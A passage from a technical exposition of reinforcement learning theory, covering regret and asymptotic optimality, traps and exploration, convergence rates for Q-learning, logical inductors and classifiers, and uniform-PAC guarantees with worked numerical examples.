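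Leike proved that if an environment is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, then the policy's regret is sublinear, provided that the discounting meets three conditions:

- Every step has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent could lose any amount of reward on the steps that do not count.
- The weights never increase from one step to the next. If they swung up and down, the agent could take its losses on the steps with low weight.
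- The effective horizon grows more slowly than time itself. If it grew in proportion to time, the agent might again and again spend a fixed fraction of its life so far on exploring.

The last condition excludes Lattimore and Hutter's weights 1/(t(t+1)).

The proof turns a statement about discounted value into one about plain sums of reward. Under the theorem's assumptions, for any ε between 0 and 1 there is a time t₀ after which the agent's expected value is less than ε below that of any policy followed from the start. Writing H for the number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the weight remaining at step m is left, Leike shows that

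$$R_m \;\le\; t_0+\varepsilon\,(m-t_0+1)+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H.$$

The term in H accounts for rewards that the agent gives up before step m to get more afterward. Dividing by m leaves at most ε in the limit. The t₀ term covers the early losses, which can still last arbitrarily long, but recoverability keeps these losses from continuing to accumulate.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent can stay in room 1 for a reward of 1/2 per step, or walk for 100 steps without reward to room 2, where staying pays 1 per step. It can walk back at any time, so there is no trap. With γ = 0.99, the walk has a value of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the optimal policy is to stay in room 1. Over a long run, an agent that follows this policy from room 1 earns on average almost half a unit less reward per step than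 one that makes the walk. The environment is not recoverable in Leike's sense, because the best attainable value stays at 1/2 in room 1 and 1 in room 2.

A horizon that lengthens with time removes this obstacle. Leike's example is the weight e^(−√t)/√t. At step one million, the next 100 steps carry about 5 per cent of the remaining weight, and at step 100 million about 0.5 per cent. The walk to the better room therefore costs less and less. With a growing horizon, every finite-state environment in which some policy leads from any state to any other is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state. (States that the agent is bound to leave for good do not matter.)

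Under the conditions of Leike's theorem, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, but the converse is false. In a bandit where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, an agent that pulls the bad arm only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of just 20 after a million steps. But under geometric discounting its error is at least 1−γ on each of those steps, so the error does not tend to zero. Cohen and colleagues call asymptotic optimality much weaker than sublinear regret, which is right where there are traps, but under Leike's conditions asymptotic optimality in mean is the stronger property.

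Assuming that an agent can recover from its mistakes helps only if that is true of the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says the real world obviously has traps, since jumping off a cliff, for example, is often irreversible. Cohen and colleagues consider this worse than the usual gap between theory and practice, because an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise, by contrast, often performs only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution.

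### Agents that stop exploring

An agent can avoid compulsory exploration by giving up the guarantee. A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with a prior probability for each environment in a class and chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under that prior. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, whose prior covers all computable environments. Such an agent explores only while it expects exploration to increase its discounted reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, because it eventually stops exploring.

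Cohen and colleagues work through a small example. Action 0 always yields a reward of 1/2. Action 1 yields a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always yielding 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i ≥ 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, the probability that action 1 already gives a reward is 1/4. Trying it once, and going back to action 0 if it fails, has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it has a value of 0.5, so the agent should explore. Suppose the agent later tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 never gives a reward is now 102/103, so one more trial at any later step is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying action 1.

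If action 1 starts to give a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent never finds out. It keeps collecting 1/2 per step instead of 1, so its error is 1/2 at every step from then on. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". When the agent stopped trying action 1, it estimated the chance of missing out on this reward at less than one in a hundred. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying action 1, however small that chance became and however much reward it might lose by trying.

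Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, since exploring can be fatal. One of them wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

How well a Bayes-optimal agent's caution protects it depends on its prior. Leike constructed "dogmatic" priors that make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay above some positive level. In a bandit, such a prior can keep the agent forever on any arm with a positive expected reward. In a bit-prediction task, it can make the agent get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. The Bayes-optimal policy is also hard to find when the prior is sound. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approximating that policy is NP-hard once environments may contain traps,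 even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

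## Why a rate of convergence cannot always be supplied

If an agent can recover from its mistakes, the harm done by a bad beginning depends on how long the beginning lasts. A rate of convergence would put an upper bound on that length. Some limit theorems lack a rate only because nobody has worked one out yet. In other cases no rate exists, or the best possible one is too slow to help.

### Q-learning, where researchers found the missing rate

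Watkins and Dayan's conditions on the step sizes do not guarantee any rate of convergence for Q-learning. In a world with one state, one action and no rewards, the table has a single entry, whose true value is 0. Suppose the entry starts at 1. With γ = 0.99, an update with step size α multiplies it by 1 − 0.01α. This world has no randomness and requires no exploration, so the speed of convergence depends only on the step sizes.

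| Step size at the nth update | Updates until the entry is 0.5 | Updates until the entry is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 7 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 1/n^0.8 | 700,000 | 230 million |
| 1/(1 + 0.01n) | 100 | 900 |

All three schedules meet the theorem's conditions. With 1/n, the entry after n updates is about n^(−0.01), so shrinking it to ε takes roughly (1/ε)^100 updates. The exponent 100 is 1/(1−γ), so the number of updates grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ), as Even-Dar and Mansour found. They also used a simple example to prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable with this schedule. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) gives 1/n^(2(1−γ)) as the best possible convergence rate for the squared error with 1/n steps. For γ = 0.99 that is 1/n^0.02, compared with an optimal rate of 1/n.

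For steps of 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, Even-Dar and Mansour proved a polynomial bound. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) restates it compactly. If rewards are at most r in size, the error falls below ε after a number of updates of order

$$\left(\frac{r^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/\omega}+\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{r}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\omega)}.$$

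The first term accounts for averaging out random rewards and transitions, and the second for the fading influence of the starting table. The second term becomes very large as ω approaches 1. For γ = 0.99 and r = 1, values can be as large as 100. With ω = 0.8, the formula then gives about 2 × 10¹³ updates, times an unspecified constant, to get within 1 of the true values. So even a polynomial rate can allow a very long bad beginning.

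Rescaled linear step sizes, such as the schedule in the last row of the table, remove the exponential dependence, according to *Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning* (2020). *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) gives finite-time guarantees for a version of Q-learning that maximises average reward instead of discounted reward. So for Q-learning, the rate was missing because nobody had derived it yet. The 1992 theorem still can't help anyone choose between a schedule that needs 900 updates and one that needs 10⁹⁹.

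### A computable rate would decide which sentences are provable

For logical inductors, further work cannot fully supply the missing rate. The probability a logical inductor assigns to each provable sentence tends to 1. A rate for this convergence would be a function that takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day. If φ is provable, its probability must stay above 1 − ε on every later day. Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction* shows that no program can compute such a function for any logical inductor over a theory that can represent computable functions.

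Suppose a program did compute f, and someone wants to know whether φ is provable. They run two searches side by side:

1. Go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ. On finding one, answer "provable".
2. Go through all pairs of positive whole numbers b and n, looking for a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the probability of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. On finding one, answer "not provable".

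If φ is provable, search 1 eventually succeeds, but search 2 never does because f returns a day after which the probability stays above 1 − 1/b.

If φ is not provable, search 1 runs forever, but search 2 succeeds. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor's probability for an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1, a property they call non-dogmatism. If the limit is 0.97, for example, then from some day onward the probability is below 0.98, which is 1 − 1/50. Some of those days come after f(φ, 1/50), so search 2 succeeds with b = 50.

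Together, the two searches would therefore decide whether the theory proves any given sentence. No program can do that for a theory of this kind, so no program computes f.

The argument applies even if f overestimates the wait, so the proposition also rules out very generous bounds. However fast a computable formula for the wait grows with the length of the sentence and the tolerance, some provable sentence is still outside its tolerance on some day after the formula's deadline. A low probability after a long wait therefore doesn't show that a sentence is unprovable, even to someone who can compute every price in the market.

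The lack of a computable rate depends on non-dogmatism. Consider a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 1 until it finds a disproof. In a consistent theory, it gives every provable sentence probability 1 from the first day, so it converges on theorems immediately and its rate is computable. But it also gives probability 1 forever to sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. A logical inductor avoids this error, but as a result nobody can compute how long its probabilities for theorems take to rise.

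Part of the delay in Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm comes from the more ordinary fact that it adds traders gradually. The algorithm numbers the traders in an arbitrary order and sets each day's prices so that a weighted mixture of them can gain almost nothing. It ignores trader k until day k, and then assigns a weight of 2^(−k−b) to the copy of that trader with a budget of b dollars. If only the millionth trader would profit from some mispricing, nothing in the mixture corrects it until day one million. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between computing time per day and speed of convergence, but left its size as an open problem. The proposition also doesn't rule out a computable rate for a restricted set of sentences whose provability a program can decide.

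### Classes too broad for any rate

Another obstacle, unrelated to computability, arises even in binary classification. A learner receives n examples, each labelled 0 or 1 and drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and must predict the labels of new items from the same distribution. Some learning rules are *universally consistent*, which means that for every distribution their expected error tends to the lowest error any classifier could have.

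For any fixed number of examples, such a rule can still be almost useless. Suppose there are K equally common items, each labelled by a coin toss. After n examples, the probability that a new item is one the learner has never seen is (1 − 1/K)^n. On an unseen item, no rule can beat guessing on average over the possible labellings. Every rule therefore has an expected error of at least ½(1 − 1/K)^n on some labelling. With a hundred million examples and ten billion items, this lower bound is 0.495, although a classifier that knew the labels would make no errors.

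In that argument the distribution depends on n. One might hope that for each fixed distribution the error eventually falls like c/n, or at least like c/log n, with a constant c that depends on the distribution. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no such hope is justified:

Let R* be a number strictly between 0 and 1/2, and let ε₁, ε₂, … be any positive numbers that tend to 0. For every learning rule, there is a fixed distribution whose lowest attainable error is R* and on which the rule's error after n examples exceeds R* + εₙ for infinitely many n.

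In Devroye and Lugosi's (1995) summary of the result, convergence can be arbitrarily slow for some distributions. Another version holds at every n instead of infinitely many. For any learning rule and any positive sequence a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … that tends to 0 and starts no higher than 1/16, some distribution allows perfect classification but keeps the rule's expected error at or above aₙ for all n. Because the sequence may stay at 1/16 for its first 10¹⁰⁰ terms, the expected error may stay at or above 1/16 for that long.

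The proof again uses coin-toss labels, but with infinitely many items of unequal frequency. The frequencies are chosen so that, for every n, all items beyond the n most common have a combined probability of at least 8aₙ. After n examples the learner has seen at most n different items, so the unseen ones have at least that combined probability, and the learner gets about half of them wrong. A second condition on the frequencies limits the effect of any single rare item, so the chance that the error falls below 2aₙ under a random labelling is at most e^(−2n). These chances sum to less than 0.16 over all n, so some single labelling must be bad at every n.

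This applies directly to agents. Let the environment show an item at each step, let the agent's action be a label, and let the reward be 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. A mistake has no lasting effect. But if the class contains every environment of this kind, an agent can be asymptotically optimal in all of them and still have no rate. (If some program generates the labels, there are bounds on the total number of mistakes, but these depend on which program it is.)

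Narrower classes do have rates. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out which ones are possible when the class of candidate classifiers contains members with error as close to zero as one likes. They call a class learnable at rate R if one algorithm has the following property: for every such distribution there are positive constants C and c with

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error after } n \text{ examples}]\;\le\; C\,R(cn)\quad\text{for all } n.$$

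For every class with at least three members, the best achievable rate is either exponential (e^(−n)), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow. If 1/n is not achievable for a class, no rate can be guaranteed for it, so no class has a best rate of 1/√n or 1/log n.

A finite class is the simplest case with an exponential rate. Let ε be the smallest error among its imperfect classifiers. Each of these agrees with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that any of them does so shrinks exponentially as n grows.

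Thresholds on the real line are a case where the error falls linearly, in proportion to 1/n after n examples. The true classifier gives label 1 to every number from an unknown point t upward. If the examples are uniform between 0 and 1 and t lies in the middle, a learner can guess halfway between the largest 0 and the smallest 1 seen so far. Its expected error is then about 1/(2n). For every algorithm, there is a distribution on which the error falls no faster than in proportion to 1/n.

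Convergence can be arbitrarily slow for the class of all measurable functions, which in practice means all classifiers. Bousquet and colleagues say that the learner in this case cannot predict how fast it will converge.

Whether a class is learned at an exponential or a linear rate depends on whether it has an *infinite Littlestone tree*, a plan for asking for labels forever so that, whatever the earlier answers were, both answers to the next question still fit some classifier in the class. For thresholds on the real line, the questioner can do this by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the threshold. If the thresholds are positive whole numbers, a label of 1 at 1,000 leaves only 1,000 candidates, so the questioner eventually runs out of questions for which both answers are possible. The arbitrarily slow classes are those with an infinite *VCL tree*, where the questioner asks about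 one item, then two at once, then three and so on, and every combination of answers remains possible.

In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) dropped the assumption that the class contains a near-perfect classifier. They measured error relative to the lowest achievable within the class, and found four rates of convergence.

| Class of classifiers | Example | Best rate if the class contains near-perfect classifiers | Best rate without that assumption |
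|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three members | Any three classifiers | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | Thresholds on whole numbers | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | All measurable functions on an infinite space | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

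Even an exponential rate in this sense permits a bad beginning of any length, because C and c depend on the unknown distribution. Suppose items come in numbered batches, with K items in batch K, and the class contains every classifier that gives label 1 only to items from one batch. A learner can memorise the items it has seen with label 1 and answer 0 for everything else. Its error falls exponentially for every distribution that fits the class. But if the examples come uniformly from batch ten billion, and half the items in that batch have label 1, the error after n examples is about ½e^(−n/10,000,000,000). That is 0.495 after a hundred million examples, 0.18 after ten billion and 0.00002 after a hundred billion. Later batches make the wait longer, and by the coin-toss argument no learner can avoid this. Ruling out a long bad beginning requires constants that hold for the whole class, which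 exist, for example, when the class is finite.

### A password that takes months to guess

In the classification examples, the slow cases need a huge number of separate facts. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a much simpler environment that has no traps and takes few words to specify. An agent types binary digits into a terminal. After 40 digits, the terminal compares the string with a fixed password. If they match, the agent enters a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it keeps choosing 0. Choosing 1 restarts the game. If they don't match, the screen clears and the agent begins again. All other steps give no reward.

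A failed attempt rules out only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible passwords. If all passwords are equally likely, no strategy beats trying them one by one. That takes 5.5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average, or 2.2 × 10¹³ steps, so at a million steps per second the agent would receive no reward for about 255 days. During that time it could undo any error within 40 steps, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in at most 79 steps.

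Kosoy uses the password game to show that even a good agent cannot always achieve a regret of order K^α τ^β T^δ, whatever fixed exponents are chosen with δ below 1. Here K is the length of the shortest description of the environment, τ is the longest time needed to get from one state to another, and T is the number of steps. Such a bound might seem plausible because K measures how much there is to learn, and Russo and Van Roy showed that regret in bandits grows only with the square root of a similar quantity, the entropy of the prior. In the password game, K and τ are both roughly proportional to the length of the password. If both are 40, with α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2, the bound after 10¹² steps is 1.6 × 10⁹. The actual expected regret is nearly 10¹², about 600 times as much, because the agent has probably still not found the password. For any other choice of exponents, a long enough password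 also makes the regret exceed the bound.

Here a rate exists for any given length, since 2⁴⁰ attempts, for example, are certain to be enough for a 40-bit password. But the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the description, so if the class contains passwords of every length, no single waiting time works for all of them. Kosoy mentions the option of accepting a factor of 2^K in the regret bound, but that factor is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an environment with a 300-bit description.

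The difficulty comes from the feedback. If the terminal rejected each wrong digit at once, the agent would find the password after at most 40 rejections, with the same K. Short descriptions and reversible errors are therefore not enough for a better bound, which also needs an assumption about how much the agent learns from each mistake.

### What a finite record can establish

Even when nobody can predict how fast a learner will improve, someone may be able to measure how good it is now. In classification this is easy. Freeze the classifier and try it on 10,000 fresh examples from the same source. Whatever the distribution, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than 0.02 is less than one in a thousand. (Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by 2e^(−8), or 0.0007.)

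Convergence, however, means getting close to the best attainable error, and it may be impossible to tell from the data what that is. Suppose the measured error rate is 50 per cent. There might be a trillion equally common items, each with a permanent label, so that perfect classification is possible. Or the label might be decided by a fresh coin toss each time an item appears, so that nothing beats guessing. Among 10,000 examples, the chance that any item appears twice is about 1 in 20,000, and without a repeat the data look the same in both cases. An observer therefore can't tell whether the learner has reached the best attainable error or made no progress towards it. In general, for any sample size and any method of estimating the best attainable error, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by almost 1/4 or more on average.

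An agent's environment may also change later. In the drug program example, the environment could be any bandit in the class whose arms may swap permanently at some step k. The observer wants a test for deciding, as the record grows, when to declare that the program's error will stay below 0.1 from then on. This declaration may be false in at most 5 per cent of runs, whichever environment in the class is the true one.

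Such a test can report convergence in at most 5 per cent of runs on the unchanging bandit, even though the program converges there with probability 1. Suppose it did so in 20 per cent of runs. Then by some late step k it would have reported convergence in, say, 19 per cent. On the bandit that swaps at step k, the records up to that step have the same probabilities as on the unchanging bandit, so the test also reports convergence by then in 19 per cent of runs. But at the swap the program's error almost certainly jumps to nearly 1/3. Almost all of those reports are therefore false, so the test is wrong in more than the permitted 5 per cent of runs.

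The argument works even if the observer knows the program's code and can store the whole record, because the uncertainty is about the environment. A long run of good results supports a forecast only on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. If an agent's steps fail independently and with the same probability, 300 steps without a failure justify 95 per cent confidence that this probability is below about 1 per cent. The bandit that swaps at step k violates that assumption, and no record that ends before step k can rule it out. Someone who knew from another source that no swap could happen after step 10,000 could build a reliable test by waiting until then and gathering enough new data on both arms.

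## Rates that hold uniformly over all environments in a class

If no bandit in a class can swap its arms after step 10,000, a single deadline can serve the whole class. A guarantee with such a deadline puts "there is a time N" before "for every environment":

For every tolerance ε > 0, there is a time N such that, in every environment of the class, the error stays below ε at every step from N onward.

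N now depends only on the tolerance and the class, so a designer can work it out before the agent starts. An agent that still behaves badly after step N in any environment in the class violates the guarantee. When rewards are random, these guarantees usually hold with a stated probability 1 − δ instead of probability 1.

Take the class of all two-armed bandits that never change and have rewards between 0 and 1. A learner called *successive elimination* pulls the arms in turn. After n pulls of each, it drops an arm for good if that arm's average reward is more than 2βₙ below the other's, where

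$$\beta_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(4n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, an arm's average after n pulls is off by more than βₙ with probability at most δ/(2n(n+1)). Over both arms and all n, these bounds add up to δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within βₙ of the true value at every n. When this happens, the learner never drops the better arm, and it drops the worse one by the time 4βₙ falls below the gap between their expected rewards.

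For δ = 0.05 and a gap of at least 1/3, the learner pulls only the better arm from step 2,708 at the latest, with probability at least 95 per cent in every such bandit. An agent that wastes its first million pulls can't satisfy this bound. If the gap can be any size, the learner needs about 5.4 million steps before it is sure to be pulling an arm within 0.01 of the best. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that no bound of this form, which covers every step at once, can shrink faster than 1/√t over all bandits.

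### A constant that hides the beginning

Researchers more often bound the regret, for example by C√T after T steps, with the same constant C for every environment in the class. They commonly write this bound as O(√T), which means only that some such C exists. Because C could be arbitrarily large, O(√T) alone is compatible with a bad beginning of any finite length.

Suppose a bandit learner's regret never exceeds C₀√T, and we make it lose D per step for N steps before it starts. The padding adds DT to the regret at any step T up to N, and DN after that. Both amounts are at most D√N × √T. The padded learner therefore satisfies the bound

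$$R(T)\le (C_0+D\sqrt N)\sqrt T\quad\text{for all }T.$$

With D = 1/3, a million bad pulls add 333 to the constant in the O(√T) regret bound, and a trillion add 333,333. In both cases the bound holds uniformly over the class.

Once C is a known number, N steps with a loss of D each fit under the bound only if DN ≤ C√N, which means N ≤ (C/D)². For D = 1/3, this gives:

| C | Longest run of bad pulls at the start that C√T permits |
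|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 million |
| 10,000 | 900 million |

An agent that pulls the worse arm every time loses DT, and the bound is at least that large until T exceeds (C/D)². The bound excludes the million bad pulls only if C is below 333.

If successive elimination has pulled the worse arm n times, the gap is at most about 4βₙ, so its regret is at most about 4nβₙ. Since n is at most about T/2, the regret after T steps is at most about 2√(T ln(T(T+2)/δ)). For T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 11,000, compared with a regret of 333,333 for the agent that pulls only the worse arm. The bound drops below that agent's regret, T/3, at about step 570.

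No learner can avoid a bad beginning altogether, because it has to try its options before it can tell them apart. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) give a short proof of the known result that, for every strategy and every number of steps T, there is a bandit with K arms on which the expected regret is at least (1/20) min(√(KT), T). With a million arms and a million steps, this bound is 50,000. They also prove that, for any strategy that meets some mild conditions, regret grows almost linearly at first on every bandit problem.

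In environments with many states, the constants are larger. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) considers Markov decision processes with S states and A actions. The *diameter* of such a process is the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get between the two states farthest apart. After T steps, the regret of the paper's algorithm is at most of order (diameter) × S√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose the diameter is 100, there are 100 states and 10 actions, and an agent can lose up to 1 per step. Even without the logarithmic factors, the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first billion steps, so it is uninformative until then. The same calculation with the paper's lower bound for all algorithms, which is of order √(diameter × SAT), gives about 100,000 steps.

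A bound can also start late because of a term that does not grow with time. For tasks that restart every H steps, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves a regret bound of order √(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For H = 10, S = 50 and A = 3, the middle term alone is 750,000, so an agent that loses all available reward for 750,000 steps is still within the bound. The √(HSAT) term is the largest only from step H³S³A onward, which is 375 million here.

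### Counting the bad episodes

A bound on regret limits a sum, which many small losses or a few large ones can use up. Another approach is to limit how often the agent is worse than some tolerance. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare the two for agents that act in episodes of H steps, with a reset after each. In a bandit, every pull is an episode. The *gap* of an episode is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy that the agent uses. They define four kinds of guarantee, each with one bound for all environments of a given size:

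- *PAC* ("probably approximately correct"): for a fixed tolerance ε, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most F(ε, δ), with probability at least 1 − δ.
- *Expected regret*: the sum of the gaps over T episodes, averaged over runs, is at most F(T).
- *High-probability regret*: that sum is at most F(T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the uniform version, this holds for all T at once.
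- *Uniform-PAC*: with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most F(ε, δ) for every ε at once.

In a PAC or Uniform-PAC bound, F must be a polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the environment. Its coefficients can be arbitrarily large, so they can allow a long bad beginning, just as C can. Adding N bad episodes to the start adds at most N to the count that F bounds, and F + N is still a polynomial.

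A PAC algorithm may remain slightly suboptimal forever. If its gap is ε/2 in every episode, it never makes an error at tolerance ε, yet its regret grows by ε/2 per episode. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms behave like this, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. Choosing ε to suit a known number of episodes helps only partly. Suppose at most 1/ε² episodes can have a gap above ε, and no gap exceeds 1. Over a million episodes, ε = 0.01 allows a gap of 1 in 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.01 in nearly all the others, for a total regret of about 20,000. In general, this method gives regret of order T^(2/3) over T episodes, while algorithms designed for low regret achieve order √T.

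An algorithm with low regret can make the worst possible choice infinitely often, like the earlier agent that pulls the bad arm only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No finite bound on the number of errors can hold for such an agent.

Dann and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small tolerances on all two-armed bandits. Suppose one bandit's arms have mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.5, and another's have mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.6. If the algorithm has some chance of pulling the second arm only finitely often on the first bandit, it also has some chance of doing so on the second, because finitely many pulls can't distinguish the two with certainty. On those runs of the second bandit, it eventually loses 0.05 in expected reward at every step, so its expected regret is linear. To avoid this, the algorithm must pull the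 second arm of the first bandit infinitely often, which means making infinitely many errors at any tolerance below 0.05.

Sukenik and Merlis (2026) noticed in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the last step works only for deterministic policies. A randomised policy's gap is an average over its possible pulls, so it can shrink to zero while the bad pulls continue. The drug program without its million bad steps is an example. Once its records rank the drugs correctly, its gap at step t is 1/(6√t), which is below 0.01 from step 278 onward, but it will still prescribe the worse drug infinitely often.

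Sukenik and Merlis proved that Thompson sampling on a bandit with K arms has a gap above ε on at most order K³/ε² steps on average. It also has sublinear expected regret, so Theorem 1 does not extend to randomised algorithms. PAC and Uniform-PAC guarantees allow an agent to behave badly for ever with probability δ. The Thompson sampling bound rules this out, because an agent whose expected number of errors is finite at every tolerance converges with probability 1. Sukenik and Merlis also proved that no deterministic policy can achieve such a bound on all bandits.

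### What Uniform-PAC implies

With probability 1 − δ, a Uniform-PAC algorithm neither stays slightly suboptimal forever nor keeps returning to the worst policy. Dann and colleagues derive three consequences of the Uniform-PAC guarantee in their Theorem 3.

The gaps converge to zero, because otherwise infinitely many would exceed some tolerance ε, and the cap allows only finitely many. The cap applies at every tolerance, so the algorithm also satisfies the PAC bound at each one.

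A regret bound follows too. Suppose the cap is c/ε², and list the gaps from largest to smallest. The kth largest can't exceed √(c/k), since otherwise more than the permitted number of episodes would have a gap above that value. Over any T episodes, the regret is therefore at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{c}{k}}\;\le\;2\sqrt{cT}.$$

With c = 100, this gives 20,000 for a million episodes. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this theorem to turn every Uniform-PAC result into a regret bound.

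The cap limits how many bad episodes there are, but not when they occur. In the proof's worst case, they all come first, ordered from worst to least bad. With c = 100, the gap can then exceed 1/2 for at most the first 400 episodes. An explicit Uniform-PAC bound therefore limits how long the gap can stay above any given threshold at the start.

Dann and colleagues also built an algorithm, UBEV, with this property. It keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability, and in each episode follows the policy that would be best if the most favourable values in those ranges were true. If that policy does badly, the new data narrow the ranges.

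The explicit numbers are still large. For 5 states, 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and a tolerance of 1 (when the largest possible gap is 10), the constants in the proof allow up to about 780 million bad episodes, before logarithmic factors, though UBEV may have fewer in practice. In some other algorithms, the constants directly determine how the agent behaves. When Dann and colleagues compared algorithms over 10 million episodes on randomly generated environments, they had to shorten the waiting periods built into three PAC algorithms by factors of 1,000 to a million. These algorithms would never have changed their policies during the comparison with the waiting periods their theorems require, even with only five states.

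### Confidence intervals that are valid at every time

A learner that relies on its estimates indefinitely needs confidence intervals that are all correct at once. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for an average after n observations has a width proportional to 1/√n and is valid for one value of n chosen in advance. If the learner checks the interval after every observation, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the interval will exclude the true mean infinitely often, with probability 1, however large the constant in its width.

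Older PAC proofs avoid the problem by making the algorithm eventually stop using new data, so that only finitely many intervals have to hold. But Uniform-PAC requires the algorithm to keep improving at ever smaller tolerances, which it can't do once it stops learning.

Successive elimination instead divides the permitted failure probability δ among all values of n, giving less to later ones, so its intervals shrink like √(ln n/n). UBEV's intervals shrink like √(ln ln n/n), the fastest rate possible for intervals that hold at every n. The term in UBEV's formula that keeps the intervals valid at every n, 2 ln ln n, grows from 1.7 after ten observations to only 6.6 after a trillion.

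Some earlier algorithms used a width of √(ln T/n), where T counts all episodes so far and n counts the observations of one action in one state. These intervals also hold at all times, but they widen when the agent neglects an action, because T grows and n does not. Eventually the action looks promising again and the agent retries it. Such retries happen infinitely often, which is compatible with low regret but not with a cap on the number of errors. In Dann and colleagues' experiment, UBEV also learned significantly faster than a nearly identical algorithm with the wider intervals.

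Intervals that hold at every time also let a learner report how good it is. *Policy Certificates* (2018) describes algorithms that bound their own gap in each episode, so that a user can intervene if the bound is too large. Successive elimination could report a bound of 4βₙ while it is still pulling both arms. This report would be unreliable if the arms could swap at an arbitrarily late step, but the class of unchanging bandits excludes that.

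### The price of a uniform bound

Uniform rates depend largely on how the class is restricted. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a uniform bound for any finite class of M environments, each of which may depend on the whole history. Its algorithm, MERL, looks for a policy whose value differs greatly between two of the remaining environments. It follows this policy for a while and discards an environment once its predicted rewards have differed too much from those received. When the remaining environments all give policies close enough values, MERL follows the best policy for one of them.

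For a class of M environments, with probability 1 − δ, MERL's error exceeds ε on at most order M/(ε²(1−γ)³) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two environments, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1 on values of up to 10, the explicit bound is about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps. The method extends to infinite classes that finitely many small neighbourhoods can cover. No uniform bound exists for the class of all computable environments.

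MERL does not need resets or recoverable environments, but its guarantee concerns the forward-looking error, which is zero once an agent is stuck in a trap. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes an agent makes the fewest such errors by jumping straight into a trap, and they regard this as a failure of the criterion.

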